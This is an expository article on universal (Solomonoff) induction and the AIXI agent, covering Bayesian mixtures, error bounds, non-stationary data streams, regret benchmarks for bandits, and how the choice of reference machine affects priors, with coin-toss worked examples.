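# Universal induction for agents that sense and act in a changing world

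## Universal induction and the agent built on it

Universal induction is a method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence without knowing the rule behind it. It considers every explanation that a computer program could express, gives more weight to shorter programs, and predicts with the weighted average of the explanations that have fitted the data so far. Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1964 in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, and it is often called Solomonoff induction. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and treated at book length in 2005, is an agent that predicts by universal induction and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Neither can run on a real computer. Most theorems about "universal" agents concern these two ideals or close relatives of them, so the theorems' assumptions matter to anyone who wants to build a working agent.

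### Three coins

Suppose someone draws a coin from a drawer of three and tosses it repeatedly without revealing which coin it is. The coins land heads with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A Bayesian predictor starts by giving each coin a prior weight, here one third. Its forecast for heads is the weighted average of the three probabilities, initially 0.5. After each toss, it multiplies each coin's weight by the outcome's probability under that coin, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

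Say the tosses come out heads, heads, tails, heads. The first head multiplies the three equal weights by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and rescaling gives 0.067, 0.333 and 0.600. The later rows follow the same way.

| Tosses so far | Weight of the 0.1 coin | Weight of the 0.5 coin | Weight of the 0.9 coin | Forecast for heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| H | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.713 |
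| HH | 0.009 | 0.234 | 0.757 | 0.799 |
| HHT | 0.042 | 0.581 | 0.377 | 0.634 |
| HHTH | 0.007 | 0.459 | 0.535 | 0.711 |

A single tail makes the fair coin the most probable again, because the 0.9 coin has only a one in ten chance of landing tails, though no coin's probability ever falls to zero.

This kind of predictor is a Bayesian mixture. If $\nu(x)$ is the probability that model $\nu$ gives to a string of outcomes $x$, and $w_\nu$ is the model's prior weight, the mixture gives the string the probability

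$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x).$$

For the four tosses above, $\xi$ is the product of the four forecasts for what actually happened: 0.5 × 0.713 × 0.201 × 0.634, or 0.0454. The 0.9 coin alone gives 0.0729, and its term in the mixture is a third of that, 0.0243. The mixture must be at least 0.0243 because the other two terms cannot be negative. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call this property dominance, and nearly everything below depends on it. In terms of log-loss, the number of bits a predictor needs to encode what happened, the mixture needed 4.46 bits and the 0.9 coin 3.78. The gap cannot exceed log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, however many tosses there are.

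All of this assumes that the drawer contains the right coin. If the true probability of heads is 0.8, the weights settle on the 0.9 coin, the forecast stays 0.1 too high, and the predictor keeps losing about 0.064 bits per toss on average. The requirement that the prior give positive weight to the process generating the data is usually called a grain of truth. Universal induction is designed to meet this requirement by giving positive weight to every computable process.

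### From coins to programs

To do so it needs a language for writing the processes down. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can run a program written for any other, once somebody has encoded it suitably. Fix one universal machine $U$ and call it the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is then the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

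$$K(x) = \min_p\,\{\,\mathrm{length}(p) : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand nines in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the nines, but a program that prints the random digits has to contain them. $K$, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, depends on the reference machine, but changing the machine shifts it by at most a constant that is the same for all strings.

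A source of data $\mu$ also has a complexity, $K(\mu)$, which is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. It can be tiny even when the data are incompressible. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have no description much shorter than a million bits, but the rule "heads with probability one half, every time" takes only a few bits. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a world of this kind, in which noise makes the complexity of the percepts grow with every step while the rules that produce them stay highly compressible. The guarantee that follows depends only on those rules.

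The universal prior gives each source $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so that every extra bit of program halves it. These weights sum to at most one, provided that no valid program is the beginning of another, a condition that the technical definition of $K$ imposes. Putting them into the mixture formula gives the universal mixture

$$\xi_U(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

The sum runs over all computable sources and some defective ones. The probabilities of a defective source add up to less than one because a program may run forever without printing another symbol. A program can approximate $\xi_U$ from below, but none can compute it exactly.

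A second route leads to the same predictor. Feed the reference machine an endless supply of fair coin flips as its program, and ask how likely its output is to start with $x$. A particular program of length $\ell$ turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and so the answer is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)},$$

where $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$, and the sum leaves out programs that merely add useless bits to a shorter one. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor. This is curious, because the second begins with no preference for simplicity at all. Among programs of some fixed large length, each counts the same. But a short program leaves room for padding, and there are $2^{\ell-k}$ ways to pad a program of $k$ bits out to $\ell$ bits, so short programs win by sheer number of copies. Rathmanner and Hutter take this as a fundamental justification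 of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler theory. That may be claiming a little much. Indifference among the programs of one particular machine is already a choice, and a strange enough machine would make strange things simple.

According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago and discussed induction there with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. His 1964 paper offered four models of induction, including a Bayesian one whose prior probabilities depend on the lengths of the inputs to a universal machine. He acknowledged in the paper that it contained few rigorous results, and the theorem that made the idea respectable came fourteen years later.

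### The error bound

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the universal predictor converges to the truth for any computable source, and that its total error along the way is finite. Write $x_{<t}$ for the symbols before step $t$, and let $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ average over the sequences that the true source $\mu$ might produce. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_{x}\big(\xi_U(x\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

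The inner sum compares the forecast with the true probability for each possible next symbol. Hutter quotes half this figure for binary sequences because he counts the error on only one of the two symbols. Versions stated for $M$ include an additive constant.

The proof takes two steps. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give it in full, adapted from Hutter's book.

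The universal mixture $\xi_U$ contains the true source $\mu$ with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so it dominates $\mu$, meaning that $\xi_U(x)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every string $x$. Hence $\ln\big(\mu(x)/\xi_U(x)\big)$ is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. The average of this logarithm over the strings of length $n$ that $\mu$ produces is the relative entropy between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are. Because the bound holds for every string, it also holds for the average, so the relative entropy is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ for every $n$.

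Next, relative entropy has to control squared error. For any two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same symbols,

$$\sum_{x}\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)^2\;\le\;\sum_{x}P(x)\,\big(\ln P(x)-\ln Q(x)\big),$$

and the right-hand side is the relative entropy between $P$ and $Q$.

This applies to the forecast at each step. The probability of a string is the product of its step-by-step probabilities, so the logarithms add, and the expected relative entropies of the single steps sum to the relative entropy of the whole string. The total squared error therefore stays below $K(\mu)\ln 2$. This bound does not depend on $n$, so it also holds for an infinite sequence. Because the squared errors are non-negative, their infinite sum can be finite only if they shrink towards zero.

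For the three coins, the same argument limits the total error to ln 3, about 1.10. If the 0.9 coin is the one being tossed, the opening forecast of 0.5 accounts for 0.32 of that. For a binary source with a 100-bit program, the limit is 69.3. A forecast that misses the true probability by 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of errors that large is fewer than 3,470, however long the sequence runs.

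The two steps do not require the symbols to be independent or their statistics to stay constant. A source whose statistics change every thousand symbols by some computable rule is also a possible $\mu$, and the change raises the bound by lengthening the program that describes the source. In theory, then, a changing world poses no special problem. Veness and colleagues also prove a version for smaller collections of models that may not contain $\mu$. The bound is then the smallest value, over all models $\rho$ in the collection, of $-\ln w_\rho$ plus the relative entropy between $\mu$ and $\rho$. With a true bias of 0.8 and only the three coins to choose from, the second term grows by 0.044 per toss, so the bound no longer guarantees a finite total. Any predictor that anyone can actually run either averages over a smaller collection like this or does not average over models at all.

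Good forecasts also lead to good decisions, at least for a predictor whose decisions do not influence the data. Suppose each decision incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and let $L_\mu$ be the total expected loss of somebody who knows the true source. Hutter shows that decisions based on $\xi_U$ lose at most

$$2K(\mu)\ln 2+2\sqrt{L_\mu\,K(\mu)\ln 2}$$

more than that. With a 100-bit source and an unavoidable loss of 10,000, the excess is at most about 1,800. With an unavoidable loss of a million it is at most 16,800, or 1.7 per cent.

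The bound limits the sum of the errors but not when they occur. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after $n$ ones in a row, the universal predictor gives a zero a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, and $K(n)$ dips when $n$ has a short description. The predictor therefore gives a zero a slightly higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this as reasonable caution about simple numbers, and the probabilities are minute. Still, a bound on the total doesn't determine how reliable the forecast is at a particular step, such as just after the world has changed.

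### The agent and its loop

The predictor so far has only observed, but an agent also acts, and its actions affect what it sees next. At step $t$ it emits an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $x_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number that the agent is meant to accumulate. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept from the history and the latest action, where an action cannot alter earlier percepts. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action from the history. Hutter models the agent and environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

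Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from reward. Much of it assumes a Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the state of the world, and the next state and reward depend only on that state and the latest action. In a partially observable Markov decision process, such a state still exists, but the agent gets only incomplete or noisy signals of it. The definition of an environment above covers both because it lets a percept depend on the entire history.

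If the agent knew the true environment, choosing well would be a matter of calculation. AIXI does the same calculation with the universal mixture in the place of the unknown truth. If it looks ahead to step $n$, it takes the action $a_t$ that attains the outermost maximum in

$$\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{x_{t+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_n}\sum_{x_n}\;R\,W,\qquad W=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:n})=x_{1:n}}2^{-\ell(q)},$$

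where $R$ is the total reward from step $t$ to step $n$. The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program $q$ is a candidate world that takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. The last sum adds the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs that reproduce every percept received so far and then print the imagined future $x_t,\ldots,x_n$, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$. The agent learns entirely by eliminating programs that contradict the history. The weights need no rescaling, because that would multiply every action's score by the same number. The programs are deterministic, but Veness and colleagues note that the rule is formally equivalent to one that mixes stochastic environments $\rho$ with weights $2^{-K(\rho)}$.

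The resulting weight $W$ multiplies the total reward $R$ in that imagined future. Sums and maxima alternate to the left of $R$. A sum averages over percepts, which the agent does not control. A maximum picks the best action, and it sits inside the sums for earlier percepts because the agent will have seen those percepts by the time it chooses. Decision theorists call this alternation expectimax. Looking ahead is a design choice that affects how well the agent performs. Hutter points out that a chess agent rewarded only for winning plays very badly if it maximises only the next reward.

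The three coins show how planning with a mixture can lead an agent to experiment. Suppose that at each step the agent can either toss, for a reward of 1 if the coin lands heads, or pass, for a certain reward of 0.6. The chance of heads is 0.5 at the outset, so the first toss gives up 0.1 in expected reward. With two steps to go, passing is better, because two passes earn 1.2, while tossing first and then choosing the better action given the result earns 1.16 on average. With three steps to go, tossing first is better. It earns 1.83 on average, compared with 1.8 for three passes, because half the time the first toss reveals a coin that is worth tossing again. The agent needs no separate instruction to explore. It experiments when it expects the information to gain more reward within the lookahead than the experiment gives up. That expectation depends on its prior, so it can also stop experimenting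 too soon.

A theorem supports the claim by Veness and colleagues that AIXI will rapidly learn an accurate model of its environment, but their claim that it will go on to act optimally is too strong as a general statement. The proof of the prediction error bound still works when the actions are treated as fixed conditions, so the bound is $K(\mu)\ln 2$ for any sequence of actions. Hutter had already concluded in 2003 that no universal agent, including AIXI, can bring its average reward up to the best achievable in every computable environment, and that $K(\mu)$ alone yields no useful bound on lost reward. Unlike a bad forecast, which doesn't change the next symbol, a bad action can close off everything that would have followed from a better one. AIXI is still optimal by construction in the sense that no policy has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted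 by the universal prior, because its action rule maximises exactly that average.

In this sense AIXI still serves as a theoretical upper bound. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report by a mostly Google DeepMind team that includes Hutter, places it at the top of a scale of machine intelligence, above human-level systems and superintelligence. The scale is the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable environments with more weight on the simpler ones, and AIXI has the maximum score by definition. A more specialised learning algorithm may still beat it on any particular set of benchmarks. The team acknowledges that a significant gap separates the theory from current practice and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to build an engine.

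Anyone building the agent has to supply much that the formula takes for granted. The universal mixture cannot be computed, and even with a simpler model in its place, a full search with four actions, ten possible percepts and ten steps of lookahead has about 10¹⁶ branches. The formula also receives its percepts as symbols from a finite set, while a robot has voltages and camera frames that somebody must turn into symbols. Hutter grants that AIXI depends on the choice of these sets and only expects no bias if they are simple enough. The ideal agent has unlimited memory and conditions on its complete history. No complete history ever occurs twice, so a real learner that did the same could not count how often a situation had occurred before. The error bound covers the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, but whether those actions produce useful data depends on the prior and the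 lookahead. AIXI's hypotheses are computable environments and AIXI itself is not computable, so, as Genewein and colleagues point out, it cannot consider itself part of its environment or reason about a second AIXI there.

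## Decide what counts as coping with a changing stream

A data source is stationary if its statistics stay the same over time, and non-stationary if they change. Most of what a robot's sensors pick up is non-stationary. If an agent predicts with a Bayesian mixture, the error bound still holds on this data, but the bound compares the mixture with a predictor that knows the true source, and in a changing world "knowing the true source" can mean several things. Depending on which meaning is used, the same mixture can look nearly perfect or hopeless.

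### What the bound assumes

The proof of the error bound does not need the statistics to stay constant. A hypothesis can make the next symbol's probability depend on a single symbol from the distant past, or on the time, since a program can count the symbols so far. "Heads with probability 0.1 up to toss 500, and with probability 0.9 from then on" is therefore one more hypothesis. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves the theorem with no structural assumptions about the sources, requiring only that the true source has positive weight.

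Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, base their case for Bayesian agents on the claim that Bayesian prediction converges without any assumption of stationarity. Standard reinforcement learning instead improves a policy based on what has worked, which goes wrong when the future differs from the past, as it does among other agents that are also learning. The theorem they cite goes back to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962. If the mixture has a grain of truth, then with probability one its forecasts approach the true probabilities for every event in the whole remaining future, not just for the next percept.

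A predictor with a grain of truth can learn a pattern of change from its past occurrences. If a coin has switched every 500 tosses for a long time, the mixture will predict the next switch. But the predictor has no special protection against a change that happens once. If two hypotheses agree for a million tosses and differ afterwards, the first million tosses provide no evidence for one over the other, so the forecast for the next toss depends on their prior weights alone. The theorem allows this because convergence can come after those million tosses.

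### A coin that changes once

Suppose somebody tosses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.1 500 times, then swaps it for one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and tosses that 500 times. A forecaster who knows both coins and the time of the swap has an average log-loss of 0.469 bits per toss, or 469 bits over all 1,000 tosses. A model with a single fixed bias does best with a bias of 0.5, which gives a loss of one bit per toss, or 1,000 bits in total. This is 531 bits more than the informed forecaster's loss.

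Nearly all of the excess comes from the second half. A learner that assumes one bias predicts very well for the first 500 tosses and ends them with a forecast close to 0.1. Because it still counts those tosses as evidence, its forecast then rises slowly and reaches 0.5 only around the last toss, when it should have been 0.9 for the previous 500.

A mixture can average over the 999 possible times for the swap, with equal weights. By dominance, its total log loss is at most log₂ 999, or 10.0 bits, more than that of the component with the right time. That component must still estimate the two biases. The standard Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator forecasts heads with probability $(h+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. Veness, White and colleagues (2012), in *Partition Tree Weighting*, quote a bound on its total log loss of at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n+1$ bits more than that of any fixed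 bias, which is 5.5 bits for 500 tosses.

| Predictor | Expected log-loss, in bits | More than the true source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows both biases and the time of the swap | 469 | 0 |
| Best single bias, 0.5 | 1,000 | 531 |
| Mixture over swap times that learns both biases | at most 490 | at most 21 |

The mixture also reacts quickly. Say the first coin gave about 50 heads in its 500 tosses, and the new coin lands heads on its first four tosses, which happens two times in three. The component with a swap after toss 500 then outweighs all the components with the swap still to come by about five to one. The same four heads move the one-bias learner's forecast from 0.10 to 0.11.

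### Coins that keep changing

The swapping can also go on forever. Suppose that every 500 tosses somebody puts in a new coin, whose chance of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This rule is short, and its forecasts are easy to compute. After $h$ heads in the $n$ tosses since the last swap, the probability of heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. So this random source is computable, and the universal mixture contains it. The total expected squared difference between the mixture's forecasts and those of somebody who knows the rule is therefore finite, however many times the coin is swapped.

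However, someone who knows the rule but not the biases has to forecast 0.5 on the first toss after each swap, whether the new coin's bias is 0.02 or 0.97. Measured against the forecasts of someone who knows every bias, the expected squared error is 1/6 on that toss and adds up to about 1.9 over the 500 tosses with one coin. In log-loss the disadvantage is about 3.9 bits per coin, which comes to about 3,900 bits after a thousand coins and keeps growing. The universal mixture's forecasts converge to those of the person who knows the rule, so they end up with the same errors.

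Better algorithms cannot remove this overhead. Merhav (1993), in *On the minimum description length principle for sources with piecewise constant parameters*, proved a lower bound for data with abrupt changes at unknown times. For almost every combination of parameters and change times, any code for $n$ symbols needs about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ more bits for each unknown parameter, and $\log_2 n$ more for each change, than a code designed for the true source. With two unknown biases and one change in 1,000 tosses, the formula gives 19.9 extra bits, close to the mixture's maximum of 21.

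Whether the predictor converges to the truth therefore depends on what counts as the truth. It converges if the truth is the random rule, but if the truth is the list of actual biases, it will always make new errors after each change.

### Naming the rival

Research on prediction with expert advice treats each model as an "expert" and defines regret as the predictor's loss minus the loss of a reference strategy on the same data. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, describe two reference strategies. One is the best single expert in hindsight. The other, more ambitious strategy splits the data into segments and uses the best expert on each.

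Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, point out that, by the easier standard, a plain Bayesian mixture is never much worse than the best single expert, but never better either. Dominance limits its regret to the logarithm of one over the best expert's weight. Its probability for the data is an average of the experts' probabilities, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

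When a mixture of the previous section's three coins, with biases 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, predicts the tosses that switch from 0.1 to 0.9, the best single coin is typically the fair one. Its loss is 1,000 bits, and the mixture comes within 1.6 bits of that. Using the best coin for each half gives a loss of about 469 bits, so the mixture's regret against that standard is at least 531 bits. A different mixture, which averages over the 999 swap times and the nine ordered pairs of coins, comes within 13.2 bits of this harder standard. The algorithms for finding change points extend this idea to many changes without listing every combination.

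Koolen and de Rooij assume nothing about how the data arose. Their regret bounds hold for every individual sequence, while Solomonoff's bound is an average over sequences from a true source. But a predictor with small regret can still predict badly, because regret only compares it with the best expert, and every expert may be bad.

For an agent that acts, the choice of rival can mislead. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) shows this for bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. In the paper's main example, the safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The other action gives a reward of 1 or 0 depending on a hidden switch. At each step, with probability $q$, a fair coin flip resets the switch.

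If $q=1$, an agent that can't see the switch does best by taking the safe action every time, which earns 0.8 on average. Dynamic regret, a common measure, compares the agent with an oracle that sees the switch. The oracle averages 0.9, so even the best possible agent appears to lose 0.1 per step forever. If $q$ is very small, the best agent finds out where the switch is and earns nearly 0.9. Weak regret, another common measure, compares the agent with the best single action over the long run, which earns 0.8. By this measure the best agent has a regret of about minus 0.1 per step, and an agent that never tries the second action appears to do well because its regret is zero.

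The example also makes the word "non-stationary" hard to apply. With $q=1$, we can describe the second action as having a success rate that jumps between 0 and 1, or as a fair coin whose success rate never changes, and the agent's experience is the same either way. Liu and colleagues therefore define stationarity using only what the agent can observe. They call a bandit stationary if the distribution of rewards for any sequence of actions does not depend on when the agent takes them. By the same test, dealing from a shuffled deck is stationary, since the tenth card is as likely to be an ace as the first. Rathmanner and Hutter call poker non-stationary because the odds shift as cards are revealed. They apply the word to any source whose forecasts depend on the past, which would include almost every source worth predicting.

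These descriptions matter because designers build algorithms around them. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each action from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. Liu and colleagues show that several versions adapted to changing rewards pick the second action at least half the time when $q=1$. These versions keep checking a switch position that will be out of date one step later, and lose at least 0.15 per step by doing so.

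Even an agent that knows the law of change cannot always match the oracle. *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024) proves that, in at least one problem where rewards depend on a drifting hidden state, an agent that has all the true parameters still picks the wrong action with positive probability because it cannot see the state. The reasonable benchmark here is an agent that knows the law and has the same observations as the agent being judged.

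Prediction and reward also need separate comparisons. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025) gives a log-loss bound that holds for any sequence of actions, but warns that the bound implies nothing about whether the agent identifies the true environment. For example, an agent that only ever takes the safe action can predict its own rewards well even if another action would earn more.

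### When no model in the class is right

As the previous section mentioned, the error bound has a version for a class of models that may not contain the true source $\mu$. Written out for the mixture $\xi$, it is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_{x}\big(\xi(x\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\;\le\;\min_{\rho}\Big\{\ln\frac{1}{w_\rho}+D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\Big\},$$

where $D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)$ is the relative entropy between $\mu$ and $\rho$ over the first $n$ symbols. The first term is the prior cost of picking out $\rho$, and the second is the cost of $\rho$ being wrong. A larger class may contain a closer model, but it usually has to give each model less weight.

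The more slowly the second term grows, the more useful this is. Hutter treats the case where the term stays below a constant $c$, which has the same effect as multiplying the model's weight by $e^{-c}$. Suppose the true source is a fair coin for the first ten tosses and the 0.9 coin after that. The three-coin class does not contain this source, but the source's relative entropy from the 0.9 coin stops growing at 5.1. The total error is therefore at most 6.2, and the forecasts still converge.

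If the second term grows, but more slowly than $n$, the total error may be infinite while the average error per step goes to zero. An example is a coin whose bias drifts towards 0.9 more and more slowly.

The bound usually grows in proportion to $n$ when the class leaves out a recurring change. For coins that alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 every 500 tosses, the best single-bias model adds 0.368 per toss to the bound, which allows the forecast to be wrong by 0.43 on every toss. A predictor that ignored the data and always forecast 0.5 would be wrong by only 0.4. The bound is therefore useless in practice, because it does not exclude a predictor that has learned nothing.

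It can also become empty in a single step if every model gives probability zero to something that can happen, such as a sensor going dead, because the relative entropy is then infinite. When the event occurs, all the weights drop to zero and Bayes' rule breaks down. A simple remedy is to make sure that at least one model gives every symbol a nonzero probability.

Universal induction leaves out only sources that no program can compute, but these sources can matter, as they do with the endless supply of random coins. The rule for drawing the coins is computable, but the actual infinite list of their biases almost certainly is not, so the rival who knows every bias is using a model that universal induction does not contain.

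An agent that only approximates a mixture can predict poorly even when the mixture contains the right source. In the earlier example with 999 possible swap times, now with both biases known, the exact mixture's total squared error is at most 6.9 for any swap time. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, bound the error of a predictor whose average log-loss, over data drawn from the mixture, is within $\eta$ bits of the exact mixture's. For $\eta=0.01$ and one particular swap time, their bound is 21.9, because the extra error can be as large as roughly $\eta$ divided by the weight of the true source. They prove that an error of this order occurs in the worst case for infinitely many computable sources. Averaged over sources according to their weights, the extra error is only of order $\eta$, so good average performance on typical streams is weak evidence about performance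 on a rare kind of change.

### Four meanings of non-stationary

Researchers generally design algorithms for changing environments around one specific assumption about how the environment changes, according to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026). Judging a claim that an agent copes with non-stationarity requires knowing which of four situations the claim refers to and which rival is a fair comparison in that situation.

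| Source of the change | Example | A fair rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed rule | Two coins alternate every 500 tosses | Somebody who knows the rule |
| Chance | A coin with a random bias arrives every 500 tosses | Somebody who knows how the biases arise, but not their values |
| The agent's own behaviour | A robot learns to open doors and starts seeing new rooms | Somebody who knows how the world responds to the same actions |
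| The agent's limits | An unchanging world too complex for the agent to represent | The best agent with the same limits |

Besides changing by rule or by chance, as in the coin examples, a stream can change because of the agent's own behaviour, even if the environment stays constant. As an agent learns, it acts differently in similar situations and so receives different observations. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) classes this mainly as virtual drift, in which the observations change but the best action in given circumstances does not. In its example, a robot earns points for touching a certain object. The drift is virtual if a new object appears that the robot should leave alone, but real if touching the old object starts to bring punishment.

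The previous section's definition of an environment already handles virtual drift, since it gives the probability of a percept for each history and action. When the robot walks into a new room, its history changes but the rule that produces its percepts stays the same. Other learners that adapt to the agent are harder to handle, because the agent has to predict their behavior while they are predicting its own.

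Change can also exist only from the agent's point of view. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as an alternative to the more common view that parts of the environment vary with time. It suggests that this alternative fits human experience, because people live in a huge environment with many others who change their behaviour for reasons nobody else can see. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the related argument that an agent of limited capacity has reason to keep learning even in a stationary environment, because it cannot hold everything worth knowing and so what it should learn next keeps changing.

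*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) turns this into a definition. Write $X_{t+1}$ for the next observation, $X_{t+2:\infty}$ for all later ones and $U_t$ for what the agent has in memory. The environment is non-stationary with respect to the agent if

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\;\mathbb{I}\big(X_{t+1};\,X_{t+2:\infty}\mid U_t\big)>0,$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In words, however long the agent has been running, there are still times when the next observation holds a non-negligible amount of information about the future that the agent does not already have.

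Suppose a coin has a fixed bias, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that counts all the heads and tails eventually learns the bias, and then gains almost no information from the next toss. An agent that remembers only the last ten tosses never learns it. Each new toss gives that agent about 0.056 bits of information about later tosses, even after a million tosses. Under the definition, the unchanging coin is therefore non-stationary for the agent with the ten-toss memory. The definition also makes the two alternating coins stationary for an agent that has learned the rule and can keep count of the tosses.

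## Choose the language in which simplicity is measured

Universal induction weights each hypothesis by the length of its program, which depends on the language the program is written in. The designer therefore has to choose that language, by picking a reference machine, before the agent sees any data. This choice can decide how well an agent does if it has a short life or if it acts as well as predicts. A standard theorem implies that the choice matters little for a predictor with unlimited data.

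### The invariance theorem and its constant

Take two universal machines, $U$ and $V$. Because $V$ is universal, somebody can write a translator $u$, a program that makes $V$ treat any program $p$ as $U$ would, so that $V(up)=U(p)$. If $p$ is the shortest program for $x$ on $U$, then $up$ prints $x$ on $V$, and so

$$K_V(x)\le K_U(x)+\mathrm{length}(u).$$

A translator in the other direction gives the reverse inequality. The two complexities therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator for every $x$, which is the invariance theorem. Potapov and Rodionov (2013) give the same argument for universal priors in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, where a string's probability on $U$ is at most $2^{\mathrm{length}(u)}$ times its probability on $V$.

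The translator's length is harmless when added to a program's length, but it has an enormous effect on prior weights, where it appears in the exponent. Suppose the translator has 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, which would be short for an interpreter of any everyday programming language. A hypothesis with a 100-bit program on $U$ may need 1,100 bits on $V$, which multiplies its prior weight by $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$. The bound on the predictor's total squared error rises from 69 to 762.

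Data can make up the 1,000 bits. How long that takes depends on how differently the true hypothesis and its favoured rival predict.

| True source | Rival with a 1,000-bit head start | Evidence per observation, in bits | Observations needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads with probability 0.9 | Heads with probability 0.5 | 0.531 | 1,900 |
| Heads with probability 0.8 | Heads with probability 0.9 | 0.064 | 15,600 |
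| A fault that shows once in 1,000 steps | No fault, at a cost of one bit each time it shows | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

An agent that lives for 1,000 observations does not catch up in any of these cases. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes the same point about sequences without randomness. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than $m$ bits, there is no guarantee that at least one of the first $m$ predictions will be correct.

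A language that lengthens the true rule's description also slows ordinary machine learning. According to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its examples needs on the order of $k/\epsilon$ independent examples to bring its error rate down to $\epsilon$, if the true rule has a $k$-bit description. If the language adds 1,000 bits to a 100-bit rule, the learner needs eleven times as many examples. A designer can't avoid this by choosing a language that makes every rule short, because at most $2^k$ rules can have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer.

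### When the predictor also acts

The theorem limits how much a poor choice of language can harm forecasts, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no counterpart to it. In one of their constructions, a machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a mask and uses it to flip the agent's binary actions before passing them to the rest of the program. All masks are equally likely, so the agent's choices make no difference to the percepts it expects in its first $m$ steps. If it lives for only $m$ steps, every policy is optimal under its own prior.

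That machine is easy to reject as unnatural, because it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer. A second machine is harder to reject. It makes AIXI expect zero reward forever if it departs from some fixed policy, so AIXI doesn't explore as long as the policy's expected average reward is above a threshold $\varepsilon$. This machine can run any program for the ordinary machine with only $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, rounded up, which is seven bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Seven extra bits raise a predictor's total error bound by less than five, but here they can make an agent follow an arbitrary policy.

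The Legg–Hutter score of machine intelligence has the same weakness. AIXI has the highest score only if the agent and the score use the same machine. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on another machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the score uses a suitable machine, a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

### The body as an interpreter

A designer can choose a reference machine on paper, but a robot's program depends on a processor, sensors and motors that already exist. Michael Timothy Bennett bases an objection to AIXI on this in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023). He writes an agent's performance as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ the hardware that interprets it and $f_3$ the world. Nobody can rate $f_1$ alone, because its behaviour depends on $f_2$. Bennett calls treating software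 as a mind separate from its hardware "computational dualism", after Descartes's division between mind and body.

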